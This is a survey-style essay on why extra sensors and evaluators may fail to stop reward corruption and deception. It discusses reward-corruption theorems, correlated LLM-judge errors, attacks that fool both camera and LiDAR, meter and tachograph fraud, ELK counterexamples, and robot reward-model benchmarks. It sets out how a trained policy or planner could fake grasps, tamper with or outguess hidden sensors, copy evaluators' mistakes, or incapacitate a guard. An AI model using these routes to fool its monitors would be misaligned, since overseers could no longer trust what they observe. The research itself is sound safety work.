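Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study the same problem when the false reading is the reward itself. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the learner observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

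Their first theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no learner can guarantee a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst learner. The loss is how much less true reward a learner earns than it could have earned if it had known the true rewards.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, every state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so behavior that earns a lot in one world earns little in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the shower's high reward is false, or whether the shower really is that good and the reward for baking cakes is false.

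An ordinary reinforcement learner can do almost as badly as possible even when corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues show this under the assumptions that at most q states are corrupt, that the robot can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are common. If ten states might be corrupt and at most two are, the learner's worst-case loss is 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1.

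A more careful learner, which treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward, has the same worst-case loss. It can suspect that some states are corrupt, but it cannot tell which ones from its observations. A robot learns the reward of the shower only while it is in the shower, so it never observes anything that contradicts a false reading there.

A robot can find the true values of states despite corrupt readings if it can also learn about each state from other states. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and readings taken in at most one of them are corrupt. If the robot can only read a room's value while in that room, and reads 0 in A and 1 in B, it can rule out only the possibility that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Now suppose it can read the values of both rooms from either room, and each time it reads 0 for A and 1 for B. These values must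 be true, because any others would require false readings in both rooms.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a robot can learn all the true rewards in finite time if it can learn about each state either from at least one place known to be free of corruption or from more than 2q places, where q is the maximum number of corrupt places. With more than 2q places, a majority vote gives the right answer, for the same reason that five height sensors can correct two errors.

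They suggest several sources for such checks, including careful human evaluation back in the laboratory and stories that describe what people value. Watching what a person does helps less, because it mostly gives information about states close to the current one. They recommend combining sources.

The result assumes that corruption depends on where the robot receives information, not on the state the information is about. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. For example, a robot might pose its hand so that it appears to grasp an object. An evaluator who watches the front-camera clip in the laboratory receives the information in a different place, but the picture is still misleading. Someone who walks over to the table and tugs at the object provides a real check.

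Where no such checks exist, they propose weakening the optimisation. Their *quantilising* agent visits every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of taking the highest. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, its loss is at most about 0.06 per step. This bound assumes that many states have high true reward. In the grasping case, a policy finds the pose much more easily than the grasp, so a random pick from the high-scoring behaviours might well be a pose.

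### What independence is worth

Suppose a learned reward function gives reward only if three sensors all report a grasp, and each sensor wrongly reports one in 10 per cent of failed attempts. If the errors are independent, all three sensors are wrong in 0.1 per cent of failed attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that in one failed attempt in twenty, a single action fools all three, while in the other nineteen the errors are independent as before. The probability that all three are wrong becomes

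0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1 per cent, which is 51 times higher. A fourth sensor that the same action fools would bring it down only to 5.0 per cent, and no number of further sensors of this kind would bring it below 5. With one sensor, the figure would be 14.5 per cent, so the second and third sensors do help, but they reduce the errors by a factor of three instead of a hundred.

Extra checks also reject more real grasps. If each sensor misses 10 per cent of real grasps, independently of the others, a rule that requires all three to agree rejects 27 per cent of them.

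A fake object is a common cause of this kind. Suppose a robot should pick up a full bottle but picks up an empty one. Two cameras correctly show a bottle in the hand, and a touch sensor correctly registers contact. Repairing or replacing these sensors would not help, because none of them is broken. A scale would reveal the error, because the bottles differ in weight.

The percentages also describe behaviour before training. The action that fools all three sensors earns the full reward every time, so training makes it more common, and it can go from one attempt in twenty to nearly every attempt. Independent errors are harder to exploit because no single action reliably produces them. A designer who measures the sensors' error rates on an untrained robot may therefore greatly underestimate how often they will be wrong together after training.

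*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures shared errors in panels of AI judges, which are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. It finds that six judges from leading developers provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones on a standard test. The errors of judges from different companies have an average correlation of 0.42. A standard formula for n equally correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.42), gives nearly the same figure for six judges and stays below 2.4 for a panel of any size.

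Adding five judges of a different kind, based on open-weight models, raised the total to 3.8. They were less accurate on the same test but shared fewer errors with the first six. Similarly, adding a crude touch sensor to a good camera may help more than adding a second good camera.

A panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

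When a common cause corrupts all the sensors in the same way, they don't disagree, so the warning sign designers often rely on is missing. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, because the error shifts the average score but leaves the differences between judges unchanged. Detecting it requires some outside measurement.

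### When the observed party affects what people see

A person who decides alone never does worse, on average, by having more information, since they can ignore whatever is useless. This standard result assumes that nobody else responds to what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* drops that assumption. In its model, the assistant's best policy sometimes hides information from the human, even though both have exactly the same goal.

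In one example, the human asks for a list of ten versions of the CUDA software. Only some versions are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones work but cannot send a message. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, which gives the human less information but ensures that any version they choose will work.

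The assistant may also hide something to learn what the human wants. A person choosing between two similar computers reveals only a minor preference, but a person choosing between two that appear very different reveals a major preference, which the assistant can use later.

People's mistakes are another reason. Suppose a command has two options, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, and a short summary identifies only the better option. The human chooses by the same kind of formula as the evaluators in the 2017 method, so a bigger difference in value makes the right choice more likely. With the manual, they pick the better option 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. With the summary, they expect the better option to be worth 4 and pick it 98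 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.93.

These incentives don't always arise. If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can send messages freely, at least one best policy never removes information in order to communicate. The paper also gives an example in which the best policy reveals errors. An installation succeeds half the time, and running an experiment afterwards gains 1 if the installation succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the human should not run the experiment and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average.

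A missing reading by itself is therefore weak evidence of sensor tampering. A penalty for every omission would discourage the assistant from filtering the list as well as from suppressing the error message. A human who knows the assistant's policy can instead learn from the omissions. If the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, for example, the shorter list shows which ones are compatible.

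Unlike this assistant, a policy trained on a learned reward does not share the human's goal, but its behavior also changes in response to what people can see. In the earlier worked example, adding a side camera only moved training from one worthless pose to another.

### Objects that camera and LiDAR both miss

Designers of self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Because the two sensors work on different physical principles, engineers assumed that an attacker could not fool both at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested that assumption on two open-source driving systems. They designed physical objects, including a slightly worn-looking traffic cone, that the combined perception software would fail to detect.

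| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes | The software missed the object in more than 91 per cent of cases |
| Printed object and a LiDAR on a real vehicle | LiDAR detection missed it in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature scene with camera and LiDAR, 20 positions | Both missed it at 85 to 90 per cent of positions |
| Simulated car and the altered cone, 100 runs | The car hit the cone every time |
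| Simulated car and an ordinary cone | No collisions |

The collisions happened only in simulation, and the main tests assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the perception software. However, an object designed against one algorithm also fooled others about 75 per cent of the time. The results are still strong evidence against the assumption that sensors make independent errors if they work on different physical principles. The sensors recorded light and distance correctly, but the software misinterpreted both, so in the terms used here the failure was a misjudgement with a common cause.

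With two sensors, the redundancy theorem offers little protection, and none when both are wrong in the same way. A third kind of sensor should help in principle, but the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a later study in which a single object fooled camera, LiDAR and radar together. It also describes an attack on LiDAR alone that succeeded against all eight perception algorithms tested, including those that also used a camera.

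Attacking one sensor can defeat a system that has several if the software relies too heavily on that sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five algorithms that combine camera and radar data against eight kinds of disturbance to the camera images and three to the radar data. Moderate disturbances to the camera images severely degraded object detection and depth estimation, even though the radar data was still available. *AdvMTO* (2026) reports earlier work in which a pattern visible only to the camera defeated systems that also had LiDAR.

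A reward model that takes several inputs has to learn how much weight to give each. If the camera alone predicted the labels well during training, the model may have learned to give touch little weight. The reward would then depend almost entirely on the camera, even though the robot has both sensors.

Checking that sensors agree would catch a LiDAR that contradicts the camera, but it would accept false signals that match. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025 and found no adequate defences that take consistency between sensors into account. Most of the studies attacked one sensor at a time, so there is less evidence about combined sensors than the number of papers suggests. Khan and colleagues also simulated matching false signals in two sensors, and the system confidently detected an object that was not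 there.

### Meters, tachographs and nuclear inspections

People have long relied on sensors in places that the monitored party controls. The security engineer Ross Anderson describes several cases in his chapter *Monitoring Systems*, including a South African programme that put prepaid electricity meters in more than 2.5 million homes. Customers bought credit in a shop and entered it into a meter at home, where they could tamper with the meter.

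The electricity companies checked the home meters by comparing the credit sold to about 30 houses with the reading on a feeder meter that measured the supply to all of them. Customers could not reach the feeder meter, and any electricity they stole still had to pass through it. The check was harder than it looked, because customers hoarded credit and meter readers lied about the dates of their readings.

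Having many home meters gave no protection against a shared fault. In one make, a drop in voltage from 220 to 180 volts set the credit to its maximum. People discovered this and caused voltage drops on purpose, which credited every meter of that make in a neighbourhood at once. The manufacturer had to recall and reprogram 100,000 meters and almost went bankrupt.

Burglar alarms have a similar weakness, since cutting one telephone cable can disconnect every alarm that depends on it from the security company. The London insurance market therefore required premises insured for more than £20 million to have two independent means of communication, such as a leased line and a radio link.

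Tachographs, which record the speed, distance and working time of European trucks, show that accurate sensors can still fail to measure what matters. In a 1998 survey of 1,060 convictions of drivers and operators, about 70 per cent of the offences involved no tampering. Typically, two drivers from opposite ends of a long route met halfway, swapped trucks and put in new charts. Each chart correctly recorded what its truck did, but the charts together gave a false account of where the drivers spent their nights.

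Another 20 per cent or so tampered with the power supply or the signal to the instrument, and about 6 per cent with the instrument itself. Convictions undercount the methods that are hardest to detect. Anderson says electronic devices that alter the signal account for under 1 per cent of convictions but are probably much more common. Even so, making the instrument harder to tamper with would probably leave a large part of the problem untouched, which is Anderson's objection to the planned replacement of paper charts with smart cards.

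Evidence from other sources helped. Italian police used motorway toll records to find drivers whose average speed was over the limit, and Dutch inspectors compared charts with delivery documents, timesheets and fuel records. These checks were only partly effective, because a driver could keep the documents at a depot in another country.

Nuclear inspectors face a better-equipped opponent, since a government may control the building that houses their instruments. Under a principle of nuclear safeguards, two devices guarding the same route, such as a seal and a camera, should not be vulnerable to the same kind of tampering. This is stricter than simply requiring two devices, because the designer must look for actions that would defeat both.

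Inspectors can also test whether an instrument was altered while someone else had it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for equipment that verifies nuclear warheads, assuming that the host country can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection. The inspector first runs the equipment with a secret sequence of random settings and records its output. After the host has had the equipment, the inspector runs the same sequence again and compares the results, allowing for the natural randomness of radioactive decay. Because the host does not know the sequence, altered equipment is likely to respond differently at some point in it.

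In a demonstration with a gamma-ray detector, the method detected two fairly simple kinds of tampering. But it tests only the instrument, so it would not reveal a fake warhead that produces the right radiation in an untouched detector. A robot's designers could do something similar by placing objects in known positions at unpredictable times and checking the sensor readings. That would expose a tilted camera, but it would not expose a grasp posed to look real to a working camera.

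### Attackers and trained policies

All of this security work concerns people who intend to deceive, such as a thief or a truck driver who knows what the sensor is for and plans around it. A trained policy can fool a sensor without such a plan, as the 2017 hand did, so comparing it to these people can mislead in both directions.

The theorems can exaggerate the danger because they let corrupted sensors report anything. A policy can produce only the false readings that its own movements cause, and it has to find them by trial and error. A robot hand won't, for example, print a traffic cone specially shaped to fool its sensors. If fooling two cameras and a touch sensor together is harder than grasping the object, training may well produce a real grasp, even though a determined attacker could have fooled all three sensors.

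Comparing a policy to a burglar can also understate the danger. A burglar gets a few attempts and risks arrest each time, while a policy in simulation may get millions, with a score after each one and no penalty for a failed trick. Cao and colleagues needed full knowledge of the perception software to design their objects, but a policy doesn't, because it can learn from the reward which behaviour scores higher.

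The policy's lack of intent gives designers one advantage. A burglar who hears about a hidden camera will avoid it, but training puts no pressure on a policy to satisfy a sensor that does not affect its reward. A touch sensor kept out of training can therefore show how often apparent grasps are real. This works only if the sensor can distinguish a pose from a grasp, and only while designers use it for measurement. If they retrain the robot until the sensor stops reporting failures, the sensor becomes part of what training optimises.

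## Thought experiments about an optimiser that defeats every sensor

Keeping a sensor out of training gives weaker protection against a system that predicts the consequences of its actions, since it may also predict what the hidden sensor will show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a thought experiment around such a system in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and let it be as capable as they could imagine.

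### The diamond and the planner

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its machinery can stop very skilled thieves, but only through combinations of actions too complicated for the owner to work out. The owner therefore lets an AI system operate the machinery and watches the room through a camera.

The system's core is a *predictor*, a learned model that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next if the vault carried out those actions. People judge whether the outcomes in such videos look good, and a reward model learns to reproduce their judgements. A *planner* then searches through action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores highest.

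Some sequences of motor commands keep the thief out, but others let the diamond leave the building while the video still looks perfect, because a convincing fake sits on the pedestal or a recording has replaced the camera's signal. The evaluators cannot follow a long list of commands, so they judge by the video and give these plans the same score as a real defence. The 2017 robot hand found its pose through repeated attempts that people could watch, but the planner makes its attempts inside the predictor, so the first deception anyone could observe might already be fully worked out.

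Christiano and colleagues list some of the ways that a video of people who seem safe and happy can be false. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera's light detectors may have failed. The camera may point at a moving picture, or the people may be lifelike machines or actors. The first two cases are sensor tampering. In the others, the camera works perfectly but the video is missing information. Discussions of the vault usually call all of these tampering.

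Christiano and colleagues discuss adding cameras that watch each other. They think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail against a sufficiently capable system. They also think an owner is in a dangerous and unstable position if they must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. A guard who visits the room is a sensor too, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

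An alternative starts from the predictor, the model that forecasts what the camera will show. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond, its calculations must somewhere reflect the swap. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report such facts, possibly by using its internal calculations.

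### How one counterexample defeats a proposal

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a world in which the method produces a system that gives false answers. The builder may object that this world is impossible or inconsistent, but not merely that it is unlikely.

The false answer has to be blatant, and the system must have the information to give a better one. Denying that someone has quickly swapped the diamond for a fake would count. The breaker avoids cases where the right answer is less clear, such as someone replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

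Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for such a strict standard. A method that works for systems about as capable as people might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. Researchers can also test many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered at least $5,000 to anyone who proposed a method that the existing counterexamples did not break. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), the Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but still had counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

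David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell had earlier proposed ideas about sensors and experiments, for which the Alignment Research Center gave them prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 respectively. Christiano responded to such ideas in the Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (2021). He saw behind them the hope that another sensor or experiment might reveal what the existing sensors miss, and the hope that hidden tampering might resemble tampering that people can see.

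### Copying a person's conclusions

Suppose the designers add a *reporter*, a model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes that people can judge with confidence, hoping it will learn to translate the predictor's information into plain language. But a reporter can also match people's answers by predicting what a person would conclude from the sensors. Christiano and colleagues call the first kind of reporter a *direct translator* and the second a *human simulator*.

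Four invented scenes show the difference. The evaluator has either a camera alone or a camera and a seismograph, which detects vibrations.

| Scene | Where the diamond is | Conclusion from the camera | Conclusion from both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief fakes the video and drills through the wall | Gone | In the room | Gone |
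| A thief fakes the video and uses a stolen key | Gone | In the room | In the room |

If training includes only the quiet night and the open theft, both kinds of reporter give the same answers, so the training data can't be used to distinguish them. Adding the seismograph and the drilling scene helps, because a reporter that copies a person with only a camera now gives a wrong answer. But a reporter that copies a person with both sensors still gets every training answer right, and it will miss the thief with the key.

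If the stolen-key scene appears in training, the evaluators label it wrongly. Training then penalises the direct translator for a true answer and rewards the human simulator for a false one. The same thing happened when a reward model reproduced its evaluators' guesses about whether a hand was holding an object.

Christiano and colleagues do not know which reporter training would find when the labels contain no mistakes. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs a way to turn the predictor's calculations into human concepts. If those calculations are far more complex than human reasoning, the human simulator could be easier to learn.

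Some contestants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping the system would extrapolate to the truth. The Center's counterexample is a system that learns to copy an evaluator that is somewhat better than the best one in training. If that evaluator also misses some tampering, the system misses it too.

### Sensors withheld from the predictor

The simplest sensor proposal adds microphones or seismographs whose readings the predictor never forecasts. Evaluators check these readings before answering questions. A plan chosen because its predicted video looks good would not necessarily sound right too, so the microphone could reveal tampering that the camera missed.

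Christiano's counterexample is a better human simulator. The evaluators' answers now depend on the microphone, so a reporter that forecasts the microphone's readings will match those answers more closely. The extra forecasting need not take much computation. The system might notice the microphone or infer its position from the designers' past behaviour. It doesn't need to be sure that the microphone exists, because it can forecast what one would record and include that in its estimate of what a person would conclude.

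Defenders of the proposal reply that designers control the training data. Designers can train the system only on data from before they installed the new sensors and leave out any record of the sensors' locations. They could also train a reward model on both sensors, then replace the microphone's signal with a fixed, uneventful recording while they train the policy, so the policy would gain nothing by fooling the microphone.

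The drawback is that the microphone can no longer lower the score of a plan that fools the camera, and can only expose the failure afterwards.

A plan can also fool a hidden sensor by accident. John Wentworth's *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* (2022) deals with plans that separate the sensor readings from the parts of the world that matter, such as putting a screen in front of the camera. A commenter on the post imagined two identical cameras side by side on the ceiling, one of them hidden. Their images normally agree, apart from a tiny shift, and would still agree if a screen some distance away fooled both cameras.

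Another commenter added that more visible sensors can make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that falsifying one camera's signal takes an hour and making a convincing fake diamond takes five. With one visible camera, the quickest deception is to falsify its signal, which a hidden camera would expose. With ten visible cameras, falsifying every signal takes ten hours, so making the fake diamond is quicker, and it fools the hidden cameras too.

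The extra cameras still help by increasing the time deception takes from one hour to five, though no number of cameras can increase it further. A planner that prefers quicker plans now defends the diamond if that takes three hours, but if it takes eight, the planner makes the fake and the hidden cameras no longer reveal it.

Withholding a whole modality is therefore better than withholding one camera among many, provided that fooling that modality has nothing in common with fooling the others. A hidden scale under the pedestal would probably catch a fake that only had to look right, but it might not if the designers also placed a visible scale there.

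### Predictions for sensors that nobody has built

Designers could train a predictor to forecast the readings of any sensor they describe, instead of installing more sensors. Maxwell proposed placing sensors at random positions and angles and training the predictor to map each sensor's description to its readings. Evaluators could then inspect forecasts from many viewpoints without buying the equipment. They could also search for a sensor whose predicted reading would change their minds, so a deception would have to fool them from every position they could describe.

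But every sensor in the training data existed, so a capable predictor might learn to treat a sensor's description as evidence that the sensor was installed. Given a description of a sensor that it has reason to believe is absent, it might infer that something odd has happened to the data and produce a meaningless forecast.

One suggested fix is to include absent sensors in training. The designers film the room, install a microphone, and film the room again. They then train the predictor to forecast the microphone's recording from the first film. This rewards the predictor for treating an absent microphone as if it were present.

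The problem is harder if the vault's system looks for sensors and corrupts any it finds. If an imagined microphone had existed, the system would have corrupted it too, so the corrupted reading may be the correct forecast. Designers could try to train this away as well by recording a robot arm disabling a microphone, continuing the recording from an undamaged microphone, and training the predictor to produce the combined recording. The predictor would then learn to forecast the readings of a microphone that cannot be damaged, at least for the kinds of damage that the designers can stage.

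In Christiano's most extreme counterexample, tiny machines have replaced the objects in the room with fakes that respond correctly to almost any test. If someone broke a fake egg, the machines would make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. No sensor that people could describe would distinguish the fakes from the real objects.

### Sensors that sign their data

During the contest, Itamar Curiel proposed making sensors harder to falsify by putting a chip on the diamond that constantly sends the time with a cryptographic signature, computed from a secret key. Anyone could check the signature, but forging it would require the key, and the time would expose an old recording. The AI system would have to keep the signal going, and Curiel expected that the best way to do that would be to guard the diamond.

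The signature proves that a message came from the chip and that nobody altered it on the way to the evaluator. It does not prove that the diamond is on the pedestal. The signatures would remain valid if a thief carried off the diamond with the chip still transmitting, or moved the chip to a fake without damaging it.

Curiel anticipated some of this and suggested covering the diamond with chips fragile enough to break under a diamond cutter. Other chips could certify that nothing had come within 10 cm or that the weight on the pedestal was exactly right. Curiel argued that enough engineering would make deception very improbable. That is plausible for human thieves, and perhaps for many AI systems, but each chip covers only the methods its designers thought of.

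The Center did not refute the proposal. Its prize results mention hardened sensors in two sentences. They refer to the earlier counterexamples for some of the approaches and say that the Center is generally interested in cases where designers cannot prevent sensor tampering.

### Experiments run afterwards

An owner could also investigate after the system has acted. Another AI might explain how to build an X-ray machine that would show that the pedestal is empty. The owner could build each sensor as needed, without guessing in advance which one would matter, which is an advantage over any fixed set of sensors.

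One version rewards the AI for proposing an experiment that the evaluator understands and can carry out, but whose result the evaluator confidently predicts incorrectly. Its supporters suspect that this would expose all tampering, because a false belief about the room should eventually lead to a false expectation. But people also have false expectations about rooms that haven't been tampered with. An AI that knows more chemistry than the evaluator could propose mixing a thousand chemicals, and the evaluator would learn nothing about the diamond from the surprising result.

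Christiano's first objection is that the AI may already control whatever delivers the evidence to the owner. It might have corrupted the recording equipment or the machinery that runs the experiment. The owner could use the AI's own cameras and motors instead, since corrupting those should also prevent the AI from acting. But the AI may have built other tools by then, or it may have corrupted the camera so that a harmless-looking video hides the information it needs. It might also accept losing some ability in order to corrupt them.

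An experiment could also do the tampering itself. If an AI can produce convincing signs of tampering in any room, finding them doesn't show that tampering had already happened. Restricting the AI to experiments that people fully understand would help, but simple experiments are less likely to expose a sophisticated deception.

Designers might therefore look at how long an experiment takes. If revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch, a room is suspicious when a short experiment produces signs of tampering. Christiano's counterexample is a system that can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes only N steps to undo. Tampering takes at least 100 steps, when N = 0, so an experiment needs at least 100 steps to make an untouched room look suspicious.

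| Steps already spent on tampering | Steps needed to produce signs of tampering |
|---|---|
| 0 (untouched room) | 100 |
| 200 (N = 10) | 10 |
| 600 (N = 50) | 50 |
| 1,100 (N = 100) | 100 |
| 2,100 (N = 200) | 200 |

The test easily catches 200 steps of tampering. After 1,100 steps the room looks as safe as an untouched one, although Christiano's post already describes it as looking safer. After 2,100 steps the room looks safer, because an investigator needs twice as long to find anything wrong. A planner searching for the least suspicious room would choose the most thoroughly tampered one.

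The result holds only if more tampering always takes longer to undo. The test would work if undoing the tampering never took more than 99 steps, or if the system had time for fewer than 1,100 steps. The result also requires that 100 new steps of tampering cannot make the heavily tampered room look suspicious, because otherwise that room would only tie with the untouched one.

### Hidden tampering that resembles visible tampering

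Even if people cannot detect a finished deception, they might recognise the actions that lead to it. A system that replaces a camera's signal has to specify what the false video will show. If it specified something slightly different, such as a physically impossible scene, people would see at once that the video was false. The actions behind a convincing video would be nearly the same, so people could mark them as suspicious because of that resemblance. They could also interrupt the plan halfway and run an experiment while their instruments still worked.

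A good example, from a related proposal in the prize results, is a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two video frames and nobody can see it go up, although the attempt is almost identical to the ninth, which people can see.

Christiano's counterexample is a plan that stops working if any action in it changes. Before starting, the system computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that would almost certainly differ if any of them changed. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the code. Changing action 34,279 no longer turns hidden tampering into visible tampering, because the motors stop and no tampering takes place. People therefore have no similar plan with visible tampering to compare with the hidden one.

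In practice such a device would look suspicious in itself. Christiano gives a more realistic case where small differences early in a plan have large effects later. Changing the action at step 17 might alter which actions are possible at step 140, so visible and hidden tampering would need different preparations from the start. The two might still be similar in some abstract way that people could not recognise. If designers reject every plan that resembles visible tampering, any hidden tampering that remains will not resemble the tampering they know.

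### What a merely possible failure shows

Christiano claimed only that these failures are possible. He thought it would be interesting to estimate how likely they are but did not try. He put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at about 50 per cent, so he did not think the counterexamples proved the problem hopeless.

The assumptions also largely determine the result. The contest rules let the breaker assume that nothing about the tampering looks suspicious to people, that no later action reveals it, and that it does not recognisably resemble visible tampering. No sensor can succeed under all of these assumptions, just as, by the redundancy theorem, nobody can recover the state when every sensor may be wrong. The contest announcement says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

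The thought experiment shows that anyone who claims a set of sensors is enough must give a reason why the system cannot fool all of them, such as a limit on its time, its tools or its knowledge of where the sensors are. It does not help an owner decide whether a fifth sensor is worth the money.

The counterexamples also require very different abilities. A system can fool many cameras with a screen or a fake diamond without understanding sensors, and the 2017 hand did something similar by trial and error. Copying an evaluator's conclusions requires a good model of people but no control over the room. Forecasting hidden sensors requires some way to learn that they exist. To defeat every later experiment, a system would need lasting control over the room, the instruments and perhaps the experimenter. The egg-faking machines are even further beyond what a robot trained to grasp a cup could produce,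 and they are the only counterexample here that defeats every sensor people could describe.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that answers questions and is rewarded when an evaluator judges its answer correct. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal under that reward will copy the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may still produce one that copies the evaluator.

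In one of their examples, a weather system reads reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed. If designers check its answers against another station, the system does best to ignore the jammed gauge and estimate the wind from other evidence. But if neither station measures sunshine, nobody can check answers about sunshine directly. Designers can sometimes extend what they observe, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when he saw Neptune through a telescope after astronomers had inferred its existence from Uranus's orbit. Friedl and colleagues doubt that designers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

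A new sensor may also be useless to the person who needs it. In another example, a drone sends its operator camera video and LiDAR data. The drone's AI can use the LiDAR points to work out the shapes of objects, but the operator cannot interpret them, so sending more LiDAR data would not improve the operator's judgement.

The 2026 theorems assume an idealised system that responds optimally to every change in its environment, though they do not require tiny machines or a hostile planner. The result about error-free training shows only that copying *may* occur. Real training methods usually favour some solutions over others, and the theorem does not establish whether they favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but their result covers only methods that depend on the system's behaviour, so it might not apply to methods that examine its internal workings.

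The practical advice in the 2021 report is less pessimistic about extra evidence than its worst-case analysis. Given a powerful system and little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They would train some of the reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that it could not infer with certainty what the evaluators could detect.

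## Measurements of reward models with extra cameras and touch

The ELK counterexamples concern what could defeat a set of sensors. Since late 2025, several research groups have also measured how added sensors affect the reward models that robots learn from today.

Most of these reward models estimate *progress*, a number that runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at its completion. Many are built by further training a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text, on videos of robots at work. Researchers can test a reward model without training a robot on it by checking how often its estimates match the known outcomes of recorded attempts.

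### One view against several

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, ran the most direct comparison. They trained a progress model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. One version takes images from a single camera, and the other from several at once.

The test used 180 attempts by real robots, 60 at each of three tasks. For each task, 20 attempts succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 20 failed.

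| Attempts judged correctly | Stacking blocks | Folding a T-shirt | Clearing a desk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view | 50 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 83.9% |
| Several views | 56 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 92.8% |

The extra views cut the number of wrong judgements from 29 to 13. Tan and colleagues attribute this to reduced occlusion. When the robot's hand covers a block in one view, another camera may still show whether the block is in place.

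They also use occlusion to explain why two earlier single-camera models, GVL and VLAC, judged fewer than 40 per cent of the same attempts correctly. That is less convincing, because the single-camera version of their own model also faced occlusion and scored 83.9 per cent, the same as OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5. Most of the gap between the older models and the new one must have another cause, such as the training data.

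A second test measured how well the model could put shuffled video frames back in order, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Extra views raised the larger model's average from about 0.91 to 0.95. They made no difference on first-person videos of human hands, probably because those videos have only one view. Later frames count as better in this test, so it reveals little about attempts that go wrong.

*Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) found a similar benefit with a robot that carries one camera on its head and one on each arm. A model that combined all three views had a lower error on every action tested than models that used a single camera. For using a cabinet, the error fell from 5.90 to 4.11 per cent.

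### Averaging scores or combining images

Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *AnyviewMeter* that using a single-camera reward model to score videos from two cameras separately, then averaging the scores, often helps very little.

They adapted Robometer, an existing model that estimates task progress, to four simulated tasks. Each task had 600 recorded attempts, of which 360 succeeded, 120 went wrong and recovered, and 120 failed. In the two-camera tests, one camera's position varied and the other stayed fixed. The table gives the average error in estimated progress when the varying camera was at an angle seen in training.

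| Task | One camera | Two scores averaged | Both videos processed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube (PickCube) | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.033 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.028 |

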